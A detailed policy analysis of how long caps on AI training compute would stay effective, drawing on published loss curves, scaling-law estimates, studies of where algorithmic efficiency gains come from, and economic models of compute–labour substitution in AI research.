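Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the losses and discussed the drawbacks of using them as a basis for limits. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values, and simple averages between pairs of models give these rates:

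| Period | From | To | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 (0.313) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.279) | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.279) | Mythos Preview (0.250) | 0.025 |
| April to September 2026 | Mythos Preview (0.250) | Opus 5.5 (0.243) | 0.017 |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview (0.250) | Unreleased model (0.225) | 0.043 |

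Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's because the companies use different test data, so only the changes are informative. Anthropic's curve has steepened by a factor of about 2.4, not seven, and only if one counts an unreleased model at the end. Between the two models released in April and September, the loss fell no faster than in 2023 and 2024. A few months is a short time for a trend, and the result depends heavily on the choice of end points.

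On the curve, Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1 (0.243 against 0.248), although it came out only a month later and belongs to a smaller class of models. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic had found new pretraining methods worth about a threefold gain in effective compute. This is a guess, because a developer can also lower a small model's loss by training it for longer. If Nesov is right, these methods alone gave Anthropic about a year's worth of progress at the historical rate.

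### What falling loss cannot show

Neither company published the training compute of each model alongside its loss. Raschka would have liked the OpenAI chart to show training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

A standard scaling law shows why. It relates loss L to effective compute:

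L = E + A × (actual compute × efficiency gain)^−α

Here E is a floor that no amount of training can lower, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The loss depends only on the product in the brackets. A fall in loss that takes ten times the effective compute could come from ten times the FLOP, methods ten times as efficient, or twice the FLOP and methods five times as efficient. A compute cap would have prevented the first, allowed the second, and blocked the larger run in the third.

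Even the total is uncertain, because nobody knows the floor. Suppose α is 0.1 and the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.2, effective compute grew by a factor of (0.70 / 0.56)^10 ≈ 9. If the floor is 0.5, it grew by a factor of (0.40 / 0.26)^10 ≈ 74. Both floors and the exponent are invented, but they show that the same published losses could fit very different amounts of progress.

METR had internal evidence about Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration there. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests a narrower reading, in which METR ruled out compute only as the cause of the steeper trend. Larger models could still have produced a separate, one-off jump when Mythos Preview arrived. In dprkay's fits, allowing for such a jump reduces the later speed-up from about 2 times to 1.6–1.7 times, which would also lower the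 2026 estimate of g.

Loss also doesn't capture the gains from post-training. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. o1 and o3 scored higher mainly because reinforcement learning taught them to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

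The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though the models became far more capable. Estimating g from loss alone would have suggested that a compute cap was hardly eroding. Since 2026, loss may instead overstate the erosion, because METR found no acceleration in capability scores similar in size to the one in loss.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a cap on training runs would lose much of its effect even if pre-training loss stopped falling altogether.

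### Most Claude models used at most 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan's post also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital reports. backslashN quotes the post as saying that many used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, repeated the statement and clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

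The word "most" allows exceptions, and these could be the most capable models. Nesov notes that the statement would be true even if Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 all used more than 10^26 FLOP. In that case, the models below that threshold would include some earlier versions of Opus, which were frontier models when they were released. The statement also covers only released models, so it gives no information about the compute used for unreleased ones.

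The figure covers the compute used in each training run. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company whose models each use less than 10^26 FLOP may use many times that amount to work out how to train them. Under Aguirre's broader counting rule, which includes larger models used as teachers, some of these Claude models might exceed 10^26 FLOP.

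Outsiders had assumed higher numbers. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both figures could be right if some companies' largest models are near 10^27. Nesov had estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers, but now believes Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and about half as much hardware. Training compute is hard to estimate from outside, even for people who follow the subject closely.

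The disclosure also means that a cap would give considerably less protection than some people thought. At g = 3, a frontier model's capabilities would take 6.3 years to fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP if the model needs 10^27, but 4.2 years if it needs 10^26. Developers had already closed that part of the gap, a factor of 10 in compute, before anyone imposed a cap.

### Caps at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26

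The table applies the formula to two models, one that needs the full 10^26 FLOP and one that needs "considerably less", for which 3 × 10^25 is an assumption:

| Cap | 10^26 FLOP model, g = 3 | 10^26 FLOP model, g = 10 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, g = 3 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Already fits | Already fits | Already fits | Already fits |
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 1 year | 6 months |
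| 10^24 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, but it would stop Anthropic from using its current methods in much larger runs. Kaplan thinks a developer might still be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP per run, as long as nothing limited its internal research. If that is right, a cap at this level would affect how companies build better models more than how soon they build them. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would constrain them even less.

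California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, according to 机器之心, so a company that trained a leading model with less compute could avoid the duties that depend on that definition. Since June, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Sacks objected to this proposal because of the cost to smaller companies.

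A cap of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^26 figure, would have blocked any model that exceeded it. At g = 10, however, it might keep those models' capabilities out of reach for only a year or less. Larsen and Dean hope for a similar delay from a cap on research compute.

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP still gives useful time in most of these cases. At g = 10, however, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after four years, and the draft leaves training below that level unmonitored. At g = 3, this would take 8.4 years. Both figures assume that the trend holds across a ten-thousandfold reduction in compute, and it is far from certain that methods could improve that much for such small runs. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent such a capability from becoming trainable without monitoring.

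Anthropic's disclosure seems to be bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, according to the commenter backslashN. The example given is Plan A, whose public algorithms are safe only while unmonitored clusters are too small to use them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. If published methods improve threefold a year, a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips, the share Plan A allows for, could after 3.8 years train today's frontier models as fast as the whole country can now. If they improve tenfold a year, it could do so after 1.8 years. The project would still be behind the open frontier if that frontier had advanced in the meantime.

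Nesov is less alarmed, because the implications depend on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Even 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the MIRI cap and far more than a small hidden cluster could perform in a reasonable time. On these numbers, a strict cap would still work today, but the threefold gain would have shortened the time it stays effective by a year at g = 3.

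## Where efficiency gains come from, and whether they appear at small scale

The formula for how long a cap lasts uses a single rate of improvement for training runs of every size. Researchers have mostly estimated that rate from leading models, whose training compute was rising steeply at the same time. If the same methods help less in smaller runs, a low cap will last longer than the formula predicts.

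### Gains that grow with compute

Scale-dependent innovations are those whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates them with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek-V3 uses, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A scale-independent method would give the same gain in both.

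This helps a lower cap more than a higher one. If the gain in Davidson's example grows about 1.3-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, mixture of experts would give a 3.1-fold gain at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and a 1.8-fold gain at 10^22, where MIRI's monitoring begins. A developer under the 10^24 cap would still get most of the benefit.

### Taking modern language models apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods produced the historical gains. Ho and colleagues' rate of nearly threefold a year adds up to 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss:

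| Modern component | Older component | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

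When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, less than the 3.55-fold loss implied by multiplying the results of replacing each one separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing components one by one can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed.

The largest change was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At a loss that a transformer can reach with about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture of experts, which the team did not test, raises the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000.

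The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the floor on loss. The exponent α, which sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without the other modern components had an α of 0.089, so those components barely changed the exponent.

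A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and others puts most extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and data in about equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one does better in larger runs.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the team uses for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each make up half of a hundredfold gain, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total. This total and Ho and colleagues' figure still differ by a factor of 6.5.

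The 88% scale-dependent share is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold. But the scale-dependent share hardly changes. It is close to 90% in that abstract and 91% at 2025 compute levels in the first version, which *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises.

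All these versions rely on tiny models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The degree to which gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. Ho still thinks the results give considerable support to the idea that gains depend on scale, partly because researchers have known for some time that some architectures scale better than others.

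Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If a company trained larger and larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything, its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone setting a cap needs to know how much developers will improve on today's methods, and a rate measured against the LSTM can greatly overstate that.

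### Advances that need compute and advances that do not

Josephson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, divides advances into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones and estimates that the first kind produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The underlying paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), combines published results with the team's own tests on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

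| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20- to 50-fold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7- to 11-fold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8- to 7-fold | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | None in training | 0.67 | 0.93 |
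| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67-fold | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7-fold | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | None in FLOP, but 2 to 4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent advances together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, reduced efficiency in the smaller model and had almost no effect in the larger one. This fits scale dependence, but neither of the scale-dependent methods the team tested improved efficiency at either size.

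The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, which does not fit the classification well. If that decline is real, some improvements help small models most and would weaken a low compute cap faster. Two model sizes are too few to tell, and the team stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000.

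A method can also be "compute-dependent" without needing a frontier training run. Sanderson and colleagues base their estimate for the transformer on translation models from 2017. One transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a competing model trained with 7.7 × 10^19, an efficiency gain of more than 20-fold. MIRI's cap is about 300,000 times the compute used to train that transformer.

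DeepSeek-V3 is the team's main recent case. Its developer had limited access to advanced chips but came close to the frontier with better algorithms, including mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Josephson points out that the most effective of these work best at large scale, so restrictions on hardware should slow progress without stopping it. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours with Llama 3.1's suggests an 11-fold gain, but Sanderson and colleagues put more trust in a controlled test of an earlier mixture-of-experts model, which trained about 7 times as fast as an ordinary one.

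DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute as MIRI would allow, so it is good evidence about methods near the cap. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from well below the cap in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. They predicted a more than 7-fold efficiency gain at 10^22 FLOP, then tested the prediction by training a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token. It matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens of text.

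The actual gain from mixture of experts therefore seems to appear at a much smaller scale than in Davidson's example. A developer could get most or all of it with a hundredth of the compute that MIRI's cap allows.

### How much came from data

Neither group tested better training data in its experiments. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas the later Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Ho finds the argument plausible because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, do not look different enough to explain the efficiency gained over that time.

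Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a public model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold.

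Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the figures above. The reason for the gap is unclear, because they also found that the benefits of better data and newer recipes were mostly independent of each other.

Their result may not hold at larger scales. A large model has more capacity to spare for bad text than a small one, so it may do better with more data of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved, since much of that research went into making very large training runs possible. Without more stable designs, for example, training a huge model can fail.

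### What a frozen architecture would have blocked

The calculation below uses these estimates to work out roughly what an approved template would have done in the past. It assumes that a template fixes the architecture and optimizer but lets developers improve their data and choose the model's size. It also assumes that the Chinchilla rule would have helped LSTMs as much as transformers.

| Date of the template | Total gain | Gain still possible | Share blocked, on a log scale |
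|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, from Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2023 | 3,360-fold | 3.7-fold | 84% |
| 2012, adding rough estimates for data and tokenizers | 17,000-fold | 19-fold | 70% |
| 2019, from Patel and Han's small runs | 15-fold | 12-fold | 8% |
| 2019, adding a 7-fold gain from mixture of experts | 105-fold | 12-fold | 47% |

The template's date matters so much because of the transformer. A template from 2012 would have excluded the transformer and so prevented most of the following decade's gain. If the template had dated from 2019, developers could have used the transformer and still achieved most of the later gain in small runs by improving their data.

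The percentages are rough because the table mixes results from different scales and multiplying gains probably exaggerates them. The 8% is especially uncertain, because the share blocked would be 35% if Patel and Han's separate gains had multiplied to 44-fold. But a template written today looks more like the one from 2019, unless researchers are about to discover an architecture that improves efficiency as much as the transformer did. It would guard against a rare large jump in architecture but do much less to limit ordinary progress, particularly if it did not restrict data.

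### How much longer a low cap would last

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by James Tillman (2026), applies the evidence to MIRI's cap. In an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the slower growth comes from the transformer, so efficiency would grow much more slowly in a period without a similar breakthrough.

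The table shows what these rates imply for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today if compute is capped at 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes AI has made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic.

| Basis | Gain per year | Time until the capability fits | Time at two to three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.4 to 2.1 years |
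| Compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 7.2 years | 2.4 to 3.6 years |
| Patel and Han, 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years | 3.4 to 5.1 years |

The slower rates come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap. If most gains grow with scale, the rate at 10^24 FLOP should lie between those rates and the headline rate. The cap would then lose effectiveness more slowly than the headline rate implies, but it might still last far less than ten years.

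A cap set at one hundredth of frontier compute would give the most protection against another innovation like the transformer. With the slope Gundlach and colleagues measured, a method that gives a 50-fold efficiency gain at 10^26 FLOP would give about an 8-fold gain at 10^24. But an 8-fold gain would still shorten the cap's useful life by nearly two years at the headline rate.

Tillman concludes that a cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that there is correspondingly less need to ban algorithmic research. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because MIRI also wants the ban to protect against sudden jumps and entirely different approaches to AI, and past averages provide little information about either.

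Tillman draws the opposite lesson for Plan A, in which training runs keep growing. Larger runs make scale-dependent methods more valuable and harder to overlook. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Plan A's regulators, who want companies to favour such methods, should therefore expect effective compute to grow faster than physical compute.

### Davidson's argument that the correction is small

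Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, with the amount of hardware roughly constant. The answer in many models depends on a number called *r*:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

As with Burtsev's reproduction number, improvements compound only if *r* is above a threshold. If past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs, estimates of *r* are too high, because training runs would stop growing during a software-only explosion.

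Davidson accepts this but thinks the error is small, and explains why with another made-up example. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times.

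The reported gain is a third too high in this example. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so compute grows much less between measurements. If the year's new methods arrive evenly and contribute equally to the scale effect, measuring every quarter would reduce the yearly error from a third to about 7%.

This answers Davidson's question well, but a low cap raises a different one. In a software-only explosion, a company keeps its largest training runs at their present size, whereas under a low cap it must use far less compute than in the runs where its methods were shown to work.

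In the same made-up example, the new methods give a 3.3-fold gain at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a 2.5-fold gain at 10^25. If the gain keeps shrinking at that rate, it is about 1.4-fold at 10^24. A correction that is negligible for a company at the frontier can therefore be large for one under MIRI's cap.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish measurements to replace these invented figures. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and Tillman, makes the same case. The loss curve Kaplan released does not help much, because it does not show how new methods perform with old amounts of compute. To assess a low cap, a company would have to train models with its newest methods at 10^24 FLOP and compare them with older models of the same size.

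### Why a low cap could still leak quickly

Past research mostly aimed to improve large models, so it may be a poor guide to what researchers would find under a cap. Sanderson and colleagues expect that if hardware stopped growing, researchers would concentrate on methods that work at any scale and on reducing the compute that other methods need. A method that saves compute at 10^24 FLOP but not at 10^26 could be very valuable under MIRI's cap, though it has little value to a leading company today.

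Better data may also help a capped developer more than an uncapped one. Tillman cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped when compute was scarce and hurt when there was enough of it. If that holds generally, developers with less training compute would gain the most from filtering their text carefully.

The evidence is also old for a fast-moving subject. The latest innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied are from 2023, and the latest that Patel and Han studied are from 2025. Both predate the steep fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

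The biggest uncertainty is reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress but was not measured in any of these experiments. Tillman thinks its benefit probably depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from rewards, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured how the benefit changes with compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may already be large enough to learn well from rewards, since DeepSeek-V3 used only about three times as much. In that case, the slower rates in the table would greatly overstate how long the cap lasts.

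## Whether a compute cap slows the discovery of better algorithms

The estimates of how long a cap stays effective assume that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap could slow the discoveries that would undermine it. The effect depends partly on whether the cap limits all research compute or only the compute used in each training run.

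### Barnett's study of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute researchers used to develop methods that later went into leading models. Barnett compiled a list of 36 pretraining innovations from papers on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in unusual detail, and on those models' predecessors.

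For each algorithm, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only to test the effect of removing a component. Barnett also estimated the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). One H100 chip runs at about 990 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Year | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
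| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these do the same calculation faster, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, up to the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

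Among the other 27, the compute used for a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers also spent more. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap, one on the total FLOP a researcher may use in some period and one on the hardware a researcher may own. About half would have been possible under a cap of roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the training compute of GPT-2, and about half under a cap of 8 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

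Barnett's full list also allows a comparison with the limits in the MIRI draft:

| Limit on a project's total compute | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about GPT-2's training compute | 21 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's cap | 36 of 36 |

MIRI's limits apply to individual training runs, and most of these projects trained several models. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations would therefore have complied with the 10^24 FLOP cap, and researchers could have developed at least 24 of them without any monitored runs. Only the draft's separate restrictions on research would have blocked the work.

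### How far the result carries

The overall figure of about half combines two very different periods. A limit of 2 × 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but none of the eight from 2024. Ideas that need little compute may be running out, or researchers at rich companies may have used more compute because they had it. DeepSeek is a useful case because it had limited access to advanced chips and so had good reason to save compute. Even so, three of its innovations each took about 4–6% of the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

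Thirteen of the 36 methods on the list do little to weaken a cap counted in FLOP, because they give mathematically identical results and mainly save time or memory. They help a developer finish a permitted run sooner, but the run still takes about the same number of operations. Of the other 23, only nine fit within GPT-2's training compute.

The result for hardware is less certain. Barnett could not find a hardware figure for 13 innovations, including all eight from 2024, so "about half" refers to the remaining 23. Fifteen of those 23 would fit on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The other eight are nearly all ways of splitting a training run across many chips, which are little use to a developer with only 16.

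Barnett counted only published successes, but researchers also spend compute on ideas that fail. If each innovation had actually required ten times its published compute, GPT-2's training compute would have been enough for 15 of the 36 innovations instead of 21, so failures alone don't overturn the conclusion.

A simple count of advances also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the transformer produced about 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, and its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule produced another 16% but took 50 times GPT-2's training compute. Weighting each advance by its efficiency gain would therefore make a strict cap look even less effective against past progress.

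However, the first paper on a method rarely proves that it will work in a much larger model. Later teams often spend far more compute testing this, and Barnett did not count their work. The omission matters most for scale-dependent innovations, which may look unimpressive in small experiments. Researchers under a strict cap might have invented the transformer without learning how valuable it was.

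Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and choose ideas that take less compute to test. The effect of a cap also depends on whether it resets. Under a monthly cap of 10^21 FLOP, one of Barnett's examples, the transformer would have used 4% of one month's allowance. The Chinchilla experiments would have taken almost nine years at their original size, but a team with that allowance would surely have designed smaller ones.

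Barnett left out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. At the time, post-training usually took much less compute than pretraining, so Barnett thought improvements to it might also take less compute to develop. That may no longer hold, since companies now put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists treat research as something a company produces from two inputs, compute and labour, where the labour can come from people or AI. If the inputs are substitutes, a company with few chips can compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, takes the second view of Anthropic's progress. AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but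 the experiment still has to run on a cluster.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 1, a company that minimises its costs will use twice as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much. If σ is 0, the ratio stays the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

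A standard formula turns this into research output, where K is research compute and L is labour:

output = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The table uses a weight of one half and starts with output at 1:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A tenth of the compute | Both changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 4.6 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
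| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column is the relevant one for a cap on research compute. Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labour and the government cuts its research compute by nine tenths. The company then does 3.5 times as much research as before if σ is 2.58, but only a fifth as much if σ is 0.5. At the lower value, even unlimited labour would not help noticeably.

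*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1, as does Cotra's estimate for Anthropic. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data on wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to researchers.

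The first version of the model treats every FLOP of research compute alike and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company has the compute to run, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

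The two versions give different results because frontier models grew so quickly. The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more compute per employee, which looks like they were substituting compute for labor. But the cost of an experiment at frontier size rose faster than wages, and companies still paid for such experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. The second version always gave an elasticity near or below zero, but the first was less stable. It gave 1.49 for the years since 2020, and 0.89 when they calculated the cost of compute differently. An elasticity of 0.89 is slightly below 1, which implies that the inputs are complements.

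The weakest part of the study is its measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. According to a later estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A different ratio would not matter if it stayed the same over time, but nobody has shown that it did.

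Under the second version, a cap on training runs can increase the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is research compute divided by the size of a frontier run. If a cap lowers the largest permitted run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and leaves research compute alone, the company can run 100 times as many full-size experiments. Under the first version, a cap on training runs leaves the inputs to research unchanged. So neither version gives a reason to expect such a cap to deprive researchers of experiments, although it might slow research by preventing the company from training better AI researchers. A cap on research compute could deprive researchers of experiments, and how well it would work depends on σ.

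### Economic models from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The paper asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. A cap that froze compute at today's level would create roughly those conditions.

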